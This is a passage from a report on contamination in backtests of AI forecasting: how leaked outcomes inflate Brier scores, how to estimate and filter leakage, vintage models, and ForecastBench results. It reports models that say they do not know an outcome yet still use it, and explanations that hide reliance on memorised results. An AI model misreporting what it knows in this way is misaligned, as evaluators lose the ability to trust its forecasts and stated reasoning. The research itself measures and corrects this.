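Take an event that happened and to which the model would honestly have given a probability of 0.3. The honest loss is 0.49. With *w* = 0.3, the forecast moves to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 and the loss falls to 0.24. The model has put less than a third of the weight on the leaked outcome, but it has already lost about half of its penalty:

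| Weight on the leaked outcome | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the honest loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The other factor, *b*₀, determines how much leakage could improve the score. If the model would have given the event a probability of 0.9 without leakage, its loss would have been 0.01, so even perfect memory of the outcome could lower the loss by only 0.01. Leakage therefore distorts scores most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well.

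The percentage of leaked questions is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage changes the score. Suppose a model has fully memorised the outcomes of 10 questions in a set of 100, and all 10 events happened. The leak lowers its average loss by 0.049 if it would have forecast 0.3 for each event without the leak, but by only 0.001 if it would have forecast 0.9.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. A false early report of the result in the model's training data could move it away from the truth.

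### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Zhang and Stadie's first method, a regression discontinuity design, compares a model's loss on questions that resolved shortly before its cutoff with its loss on questions that resolved shortly after. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The size of any sudden rise in loss at the cutoff is therefore the leakage at that date.

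The method works only if performance without leakage wouldn't jump at the cutoff and testers have the right cutoff date. It tends to underestimate leakage, because training data often contain little about the final weeks before the cutoff, and because some outcomes that became official after the cutoff were practically settled before it. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To extend the estimate to questions from years earlier, testers would have to assume how the score without leakage behaved over that period.

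The date when a model's knowledge ends can be hard to find. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated financial facts and found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Such a model could have memorised many older outcomes and still show no change in accuracy at its stated cutoff. For GPT-5, the measured and stated dates agreed.

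The second method, a difference-in-differences design, uses a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's loss rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, while the control's rises by 0.02. The control's increase reflects recency and changes in difficulty, so the remaining 0.04 is the estimated effect of leakage.

The control can be a worse forecaster, because a constant gap between the models cancels out. But without leakage, its performance must change between the two periods by the same amount as the tested model's. A very weak model has so little information about recent events that it has almost no recency advantage to lose, and testers will then mistake the stronger model's recency advantage for leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed this by testing Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from 2026. The estimated leakage wasn't significantly above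 zero when the control was GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance as the closer match, but it rose to 0.055 when the control was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

If either method gives a credible value of *B* for the whole backtest, testers can add it to the measured Brier score. For example, a score of 0.12 with an inflation of 0.04 becomes 0.16. Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in many wordings. That method can only detect leakage, and for leading models it failed a reliability check that they had set in advance.

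### A test with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie tested the methods by planting leaks of known size. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on 95 million tokens (word fragments) each, including invented news reports about forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both copies, except that the outcomes were removed from the second copy's reports, so it gained the same recent background knowledge without the answers.

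The experiment covered 988 questions on which the original model had been uncertain. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 reports. They measured inflation as the difference in Brier loss between the two copies:

- With no reports, the difference was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- A single report was worth about 0.01, and 16 reports about 0.04.
- With 64 reports, the inflation reached 0.063, about twice the gap between Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system and the human crowd.

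As the formula predicts, inflation was largest on the hardest questions. With 64 reports, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for three of the five difficulty groups with 64 reports, and for four of the five with 16. The formula overestimated inflation on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

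Zhang and Stadie then looked for a jump at the date that served as the cutoff. The jump was 0.052 in the copy with the leaks and 0.012 in the other copy. They found no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The method therefore detected the leak and dated it correctly, but the 0.052 jump was about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question.

Part of the excess arose because the training also taught the model to lean towards No, since 83% of the outcomes in the planted reports were No. This lean hurt its forecasts after the cutoff more than those before it, which made the jump larger. Zhang and Stadie conclude that a jump measures the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, which can differ from the amount by which memory improved the earlier scores.

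The experiment used a single base model and light extra training, whereas real leaks come mostly from the main stage of training. Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern in the Hubble models, whose developers had planted test material during that stage. One copy of the material raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 256 copies raised it by about 40. But the tests were ordinary knowledge tests without dates, so they can't show whether the methods separate leakage from recency.

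### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in four deployed models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) at their stated cutoffs. They used a pool of 1,646 resolved market questions and compared each model with two others whose cutoffs were in January 2026. None showed a significant jump at its own cutoff, and the estimates ranged from −0.051 to +0.034.

In a separate comparison of five models with matched controls, no estimate was significantly above zero either. All five had done better on the earlier questions, so the usual comparison would have suggested leakage.

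These results don't show that the models were free of leakage. The smallest effects the tests could reliably detect were between 0.05 and 0.11 in the first comparison and between 0.046 and 0.098 in the second. In the planted experiment, 16 reports per question inflated the score by only about 0.04, which most of these tests would probably have missed. An effect of that size could still reverse the ranking of two good forecasters.

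The second comparison could also miss leakage that inflated scores equally on both sides of the July 2025 boundary that Zhang and Stadie used. The cutoff of the main model tested, Qwen3.5-35B, is stated only as 2026, so its training data may include outcomes from both sides.

GPT-5.5 did show a jump in a comparison with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had made for *ForecastBench* before the outcomes existed. Its advantage over them fell by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its stated cutoff of December 2025. Allowing for a gradual trend reduced the jump only to 0.074. The largest jump at dates with no cutoff was 0.048.

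This is fairly good evidence of leakage near the cutoff, but it is based on only 60 questions from before that date and 339 from after. Comparing GPT-5.5 with models from other companies gave a jump of only 0.034, which wasn't significant. Zhang and Stadie think that figure is too low, presumably because the other models' cutoffs came only a month later. Testers can't correct a GPT-5.5 backtest by adding 0.078 to its score, because that jump may include side effects and applies only near the cutoff.

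The same method worked on programming problems, where researchers had already documented contamination. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of problems solved showed a significant jump of about 0.09 at the model's own cutoff, and no significant jump at any other date tested.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to try to prevent leakage is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Sarkar and Vafa ran an early test with Llama 2, a model from 2023. They gave it extracts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information available by the time of the call. It mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, although nobody had used the term in 2019. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.2%.

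Counting such slips gives only a minimum, because a model can use what it knows without naming it. The model mentioned pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains 35% more often in the risks it predicted for 2020 than in those it predicted for 2019 from calls held a year earlier. Sarkar and Vafa also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies, using only information from before election day. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, it was right 70 to 80% of the time. Nobody should be able to forecast such close races that well, so the model probably remembered many of the results, unless the biographies included facts from after the election.

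Newer models did no better at ignoring economic data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, based on only a handful of quarters.

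Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to answer forecasting questions using only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the questions, all from Metaculus tournaments, had resolved before every model's cutoff, and about 275 after every model's cutoff. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly.

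The remaining 52% isn't a clean measure of leakage, because it comes from the kind of before-and-after comparison Zhang and Stadie criticise. Li and colleagues checked that the two sets were about equally hard for people. The Metaculus crowd's early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. But people forecast each question soon after it opened, whereas the models were told to forecast all of them as if it were January 2023. The older questions were at most about 15 months away from that date and the newer ones more than two years, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably have done worse on the newer ones.

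Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, their scores were close, at 0.23 and 0.21 respectively. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have remembered the outcomes or only the news leading up to them, but it had been told to ignore both.

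Li and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning. Under the instruction, more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the models still did better on the older questions. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events slightly less often than the others but had a larger remaining gap (0.097 against 0.067). These results support Murphy's caution about relying on a search of the models' reasoning for later facts.

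Qian and colleagues measured models' accuracy separately from their claims about what they know. They used 2,226 dated facts about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, the model had to choose a value and label its answer as already known or predicted. They scored accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would get about 27% right.

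When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict these values without giving a date, it claimed to know the answer in 39% of cases. When they told it to assume the date was the end of the previous month, that figure fell to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In one case, they told it the date was December 31, 2020 and asked for Intel's closing share price at the end of January. GPT-5 said it didn't know the outcome but "predicted" $55.51, which was the correct option of the four.

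Testers might instead ask the model which outcomes it knows and discard those questions, but this worked badly for GPT-5. When it claimed not to know a fact, it still picked the right value out of four 75% of the time if the fact came from before the end of its measured knowledge, compared with 33% for later facts. Picking among four values is easier than forecasting a political event. Trends that the model could legitimately extend may account for some correct answers, but they can't easily explain the difference, because they would also have helped on the later facts.

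Even if telling a model to ignore later events lowered its accuracy, that wouldn't prove the instruction had worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that any answer has two possible explanations. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real forecasting error, or the model may have memorized the outcome and be imitating what a forecaster of the time would have said. The same applies to a model trained to "forget" later events, unless researchers can verify from its internal workings that the knowledge is gone.

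An instruction to answer as of a past date is still useful when the question resolves after the model's cutoff, as in Wang and colleagues' test, because it sets the date to forecast from.

### Hiding names and dates

If a model can't recognise the company or event in a question, it can't recall the outcome. Some financial researchers have therefore removed names and dates from the text they give to models.

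Models often recognise the subject of a text even after identifying details are removed. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified the company in 70% of them. Removing product names as well reduced this only to 61%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a more thorough method that also replaced numbers and places. GPT-4o still correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text that mentioned production delays, a large order and a network of retail design centers. It recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85% of those from each of the four other big technology companies tested.

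These are unusually well-known companies, and a model may be worse at naming obscure ones. But leakage is possible even when the model can't name the company, because it may still recognise the industry and the period, and have learned in training that companies of that kind did badly the next year.

Hiding more detail also removes evidence that a forecaster could legitimately use. For example, Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" may mean one thing at a manufacturer and another at a technology company. If a model then forecasts badly, testers can't tell whether it lacks skill or the remaining text was too vague. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore consider a test valid only if knowledge of later events makes no difference to the model's answer on the masked text and the model still does better than a simple baseline.

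Some evidence favors masking. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Glasserman and Lin found that forecasts from anonymised headlines did better than forecasts from the originals, even within the training period. This suggests general associations with a company's name distracted the model more than memory of later events helped it. Masking suits tasks with many similar cases, such as judging company news. It would be much harder to use for a question about a particular war or election, because removing the names would remove most of the information a forecaster needs.

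### Checking each claim

A more elaborate approach is to check the reasons a model gives for its forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single factual claims and search for the date each became public. They count a claim as leaked if it became public after the as-of date.

They then estimate how much each claim affected the forecast. The model answers again with different subsets of its claims, and each claim gets a Shapley value, its average effect over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total size of these effects, whether they raised or lowered the forecast. If three claims have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is leaked, the rate is 50%, although only a third of the claims are leaked.

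The same check can also filter out leaked claims. In the TimeSPEC system, a model searches the web with a date limit and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising program removes the leaked claims, and the model searches again for older evidence to replace them. After a second check, the system makes its final forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with three models on 2,769 questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before all the models' cutoffs. On those older questions, the filter greatly reduced the measured leakage at a small cost in Brier score:

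| Model | Leakage rate, search only | Leakage rate, TimeSPEC | Brier score, search only | Brier score, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

The filter may have worsened the Brier scores by removing leaked answers, by removing useful evidence from before the as-of date, or both. Zhang and colleagues report that performance fell more on tasks that depend more on later information, such as ranking shares by their future returns, than on forecasting court decisions. This is consistent with the filter removing leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out the loss of useful earlier evidence.

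More seriously, the leakage rate covers only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues' results show that a model can give reasons that contain no leaked information and still benefit from what it knows about the outcome. In TimeSPEC, the model that writes the final forecast still has the same memory. It can give more weight to the approved claims that point towards the outcome it remembers, and it may have mentioned those claims because they point that way. A leakage rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that leakage accounts for only 1% of the model's accuracy.

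The filter is better suited to leaks that come through search. The other 827 questions resolved after all three models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. With date-limited search alone, the leakage rate on these questions was between 16.7% and 18.5%, depending on the model. TimeSPEC reduced it to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

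## Can a model be trained that does not know the future?

All the corrections above leave the outcomes in the model's memory. Developers can keep the outcomes out by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, and several teams have done this. These "vintage" models still contain traces of later text, and they are much weaker than the models people consult. Nobody seems to have published scored forecasts from the largest vintage model.

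### What Evans proposed

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes using events up to 2024 to backtest a model trained on data up to 2019. Testers could check whether the model predicts the pandemic. They could also show it the early evidence and ask what would happen over the next six months, a question human forecasters often got wrong. The aim is to learn which search tools, prompts and extra training turn a raw model into a good forecaster.

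Models with earlier cutoffs could be used to test whether a model can come up with new ideas. Evans would ask a model trained up to 1989 to invent the web or behavioral economics. Testers could give a model trained up to 1900 the physics that preceded special relativity, then measure how surprising Einstein's theory is to the model, or whether it can work out the missing steps from hints.

The main obstacle for the older cutoffs is a shortage of text. Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words. Much of the best writing from before 1900 survives, but the total amount of text is far too small. For a cutoff around 2020, most of the best material exists, such as scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias. The missing text is mostly social media and ordinary web pages, which matter less for forecasting. The main obstacle for that cutoff is the cost of training, which might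 be $200 million or more for a leading model.

Another language model could paraphrase the old documents to produce more training text. A modern model might introduce later facts, so Evans suggests first training a weak 1900 model on clean text, then using its paraphrases to train a better one. The paraphrases would add more text and more varied wording, but no new information about the world of 1900.

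Even a collection of genuine old documents reflects later events a little, because people preserve what they have come to care about. A library is more likely to have kept and scanned a pamphlet if its author later became famous. Evans accepts that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable but thinks it can be made small enough for the tests to be useful.

He also has two ideas for saving money. One is to train a model on text in date order up to the end of 2021 and then copy it. One copy trains on the text up to 2021 again, while the other continues with text from 2022–2024. The developer pays for the shared training only once, although the unusual order may make both models slightly worse. The vintage model would also share most of its training with the current one, so its results would be better evidence about the current one.

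The other idea is to train a single model on documents from all periods, each labeled with its date, and then prompt it to answer as of a particular date. Evans says that later information could still contaminate its answers, and he would use it only alongside true vintage models. The previous section's results support his caution, since models told to answer as of an earlier date still used later information. Those models hadn't been trained with systematic date labels, so labels might work better than instructions, but testers would have to show that they do.

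### A model of the world before 1931

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works published in the United States through 1930 are now in the public domain.

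For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 closed about half the gap on tests of knowledge.

They suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects and bad scans. Software converted every page from an image into text and made many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would give the model knowledge of the future.

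### Why surprise is not a forecast

The closest thing to a forecasting test of talkie used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Levine and colleagues measured how surprising each description was to the model and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

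A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The text's surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, usually to base 2. Dividing the surprise by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English character. At 1 bit per byte, each additional character halves the probability on average.

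This number alone doesn't give the probability the model assigned to the event, because a forecast has to compare the event with an alternative. Take the sentences "In 1931 Britain left the gold standard" and "In 1931 Britain kept the gold standard", each 38 bytes long. Suppose a model's surprise is 38 bits for the first and 40 for the second. The averages are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 1.05 bits per byte, but the 2-bit difference means that the model assigns the first sentence four times the probability of the second. If these are the only two possibilities, its forecast that Britain would leave is 0.8. Britain did leave that September, so the Brier score would be 0.04.

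The *New York Times* descriptions have no such alternatives. They also cover only events that happened and that editors later thought important, so a model that predicted every imaginable upheaval would score well on them.

Surprise also depends on wording. A report of a television broadcast in 1955 would surprise a model that had rarely seen the word "television", even if the event was easy to foresee. This effect can be strong, as in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. When models were scored by the likelihood they gave to each answer, the raw version of talkie came first in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance because they gave authentic answers from the period a lower likelihood than modern answers.

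*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their own cutoffs, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder for any model to predict. But Llama was trained on text that covers the later events and uses the later vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the rise in the vintage models' surprise.

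Levine and colleagues call their test an early attempt and plan better ones. For now, the published evidence about talkie's foresight consists mostly of conversations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports an answer from talkie that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that another user got the answer that a world war would break out in 1936. Neither answer can be scored because neither includes a probability, and the contradiction suggests that a tester would have to ask many times and average the answers.

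The as-of date is uncertain too. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports a pre-release test in which talkie was asked 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. This may explain why talkie predicted, in a reply to The Decoder, that steamships would take ten days between London and New York in 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 took about five. A fair test would have to state the date in every question and check that the model's answers fit it.

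### Later knowledge in old text

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed three New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A correct forecast of the war would therefore be no evidence that it can predict events.

Such facts can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. Luo and colleagues, who built the model, traced both leaks to library data that sometimes dated a journal by the year its series began,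 so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter.

To see how common such leaks are, they asked several vintage models to explain events and give the year of each. The chat version of talkie got both the explanation and the year right for 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 later ones. When an answer only had to include correct information about the event, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. TypewriterLM did much worse on the earlier events, scoring at best 6.2% when the year was required and about 20% when it wasn't. Its leakage was at most 0.6%, even without the year requirement.

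These rates are encouraging, but a model that can recall only a third of the history it was meant to learn may fail to recall most of what leaked. The stricter measure would also miss some real leaks, because a model can benefit from a fact it remembers only roughly. For example, in its answer about Roosevelt, talkie dated two laws from 1933 to 1935.

Modern influence can also enter during the later training that turns a raw model into one that answers questions. Levine and colleagues began this stage with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behavior less authentic, and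 an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists afterward. Sonnet could also have given higher ratings to answers that fit what actually happened, although nobody has shown that it did.

Testers can avoid this problem by using the raw version, but it is much harder to question, and it explained and dated only 2.9% of the earlier events correctly. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built every training answer from words in a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of common function words. They still used Claude to write an initial set of 1,000 questions, which people then checked. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges.

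### Criticism from historians

Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, published *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) on the website ActiveHistory in July 2026. They argue that talkie's training text overrepresents white, male and elite writers because it comes only from digitised English printed works. As a result, the model's bigoted answers appear to represent 1930 as a whole. Farr discussed the choice of sources with Levine and Radford five months before talkie's release and found them only vaguely interested.

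The critics also say there is no proof that talkie can predict anything, and that researchers can't reproduce the experiment because the training data is unpublished. They are right that the surprise test doesn't prove forecasting skill, but they exaggerate when they write that the announcement "assertively claims" such skill, because it presents the test as a first step. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run a similar test, and Luo and colleagues found the same general pattern with different events. But without the training data, outsiders can't search for the documents that caused a leak.

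The narrow choice of sources matters for forecasting as well as for history. A forecaster in 1930 who wanted to know whether India would become independent would have benefited from reading the movement's own newspapers, many of which weren't in English. If talkie gave a poor forecast, we couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the model had never seen the relevant evidence.

Levine and colleagues don't appear to have answered the critique publicly, but some of their earlier statements are relevant to it. In their announcement, they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more perspectives. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, they left offensive views in the data because removing them would distort the historical record. The training text was still unpublished when the critics wrote, although Willison (2026) had hoped in April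 that the team would release it, since it is out of copyright.

They had also hoped to release a much stronger model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their website still described it as a future release. Other groups have published models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese. These models widen the range of sources but were trained on much less text than talkie.

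### Yearly models for finance

Finance researchers have a more practical reason to build clean models. They want to know whether a language model that reads company news could have predicted share prices, and testing this takes many years of data. Several groups have therefore trained series of models with cutoffs one year apart.

The ChronoGPT series has training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds instruction-tuned versions, and the tuning also uses only text from before the cutoff. The 1999 version can therefore be tested on more than two decades of events that can't have been in its training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers 2013 to 2024 with twelve models, each trained from scratch.

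These models can help measure look-ahead bias, finance researchers' term for leakage through training. The ChronoGPT paper recommends comparing its models with ordinary ones of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B, and describes the result as a conservative lower bound, which makes most sense as a bound on skill without leakage. Suppose the 1999 model correctly predicts whether a share will rise 53% of the time, and an ordinary model does so 58% of the time. The 1999 model's 3 points above chance do not come from remembered outcomes, and a stronger model without leakage might do better. The ordinary model's additional 5 points may come from leakage, better understanding of language, or more recent knowledge of the companies. Those 5 points are therefore an upper bound on leakage, if the 1999 model is no better than the ordinary one would have been without leakage.

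All these models are small:

| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | 2013 to 2024, depending on the version | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens per version |

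Evans's figure of 50 trillion words is nearly 200 times the size of talkie's training text and 500 times the size of a DatedGPT model's. The models in the yearly series are small mainly because training them takes so much computing. One DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips, and a series repeats that for every year. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in the yearly finance series have 4 billion parameters.

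### Cleanliness against capability

The less a model knows about the future, the less it resembles the model whose judgment is being evaluated. When *Chronologic* had models write out their answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge of the past, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie forecast badly, that would be almost no evidence about how well a model that knows so much more would forecast.

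Part of talkie's apparent weakness comes from being tested in modern English. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model must choose the right continuation of an everyday scene, and rewrote it in older prose. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while talkie's stayed at about 52%. But Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters and is far weaker than the leading models, so nearly matching it doesn't put talkie close to them.

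Developers can still use a vintage model to test a forecasting method. They could have it answer a thousand questions about the years after its cutoff, with and without a scaffold, the program that makes a model search and combine several answers. If the scaffold improved the Brier score, remembered outcomes couldn't explain the improvement, apart from the small leaks described above. The scaffold might not help GPT-6 Astra, though, because averaging ten forecasts may correct a weak model's erratic guesses but do little for a model whose guesses already agree.

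Levine and colleagues also want to use vintage models to measure a scaling trend. They would train models of several sizes with the same cutoff, score them on the same questions and see how quickly forecasts improve with size and worsen with distance from the cutoff. They have run a similar test on programming, in which they gave vintage models a few examples of Python code and asked for new programs. Performance improved slowly with model size, but the correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples.

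Extrapolating the trend for forecasting would require some models that beat a constant forecast of 0.5, and the extrapolation would have to reach far beyond the largest of them. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The extrapolation would have to cover everything developers have added since, including new kinds of training as well as greater size.

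A cutoff of 2019 would leave a much smaller gap, because text is plentiful and a developer with enough money could use its current methods. Forking would make the two models even more similar. The developer could then test a model similar to its own product on years of clean questions. That model would still lack the product's knowledge of recent events, and the developer would have to repeat the process whenever it changed its training methods.

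## How do AI systems score on questions whose answers nobody knows yet?

On live questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as small groups of top human forecasters, though they were clearly behind as recently as mid-2025. Most of the evidence comes from *ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Outcomes can't leak into these tests, but on *ForecastBench* the people and the AI systems answered different questions, and a system can score well by repeating a market price.

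### How *ForecastBench* compares forecasters

Each round begins ten days before the forecasts are due, when a program draws questions from a bank that it updates every night. Rounds now have 500 questions, down from the original 1,000. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two kinds:

- Dataset questions, 250 per round, come from fixed templates that the program fills in with data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. Forecasters answer for up to eight deadlines.
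- Market questions, also 250 per round, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already forecasting or betting on them. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give a single probability.

Developers can enter any system on the main leaderboard, Tournament, including ones that search the web or combine several models. The prompts for market questions include the market price from the day the program drew the questions. A separate leaderboard, Baseline, is for plain models without tools or market prices.

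All the superforecasters' scores come from one round in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters in that round. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. The leaderboard weights market and dataset questions equally, so those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score. The other half comes from 521 dataset results, counting each deadline separately.

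The AI systems now on the leaderboard answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore Zhang and Stadie's gain over the crowd with the sign reversed, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

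Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. Its method, called two-way fixed effects, assigns a number to each forecaster and each question so that the two numbers add up as closely as possible to the forecaster's actual score on that question. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions from 2024 and an older model scored 0.14 on the same questions. On questions from 2026, a new system scored 0.12 and the older model scored 0.17. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.04 and the new system beat it by 0.05, so the method puts the new system 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, even though they never answered the same questions.

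This method can be biased because the older model has less information about 2026 than about 2024, so it would do worse on the later questions even if they were no harder. The method would then overestimate their difficulty and make the new system look better than it is. To limit this, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training cutoff is more than a year old. Comparing the superforecasters' 2024 scores with those of 2026 systems therefore requires a chain of several models, and each link adds some error.

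The adjustment is still much better than none. Dominus cites simulations by the institute in which the adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unreliable. Until then, a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone. A system appears there once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

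### From a clear gap to likely parity

When Karger and colleagues published the first results in 2024, the superforecasters were well ahead of every language model. Even the public's median forecast did about as well as the best models.

By October 2025, several models had overtaken the public. Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4.5, the best model, an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. These published scores have an average difficulty added back, so they look like ordinary Brier scores. GPT-4, from 2023, had scored 0.131. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

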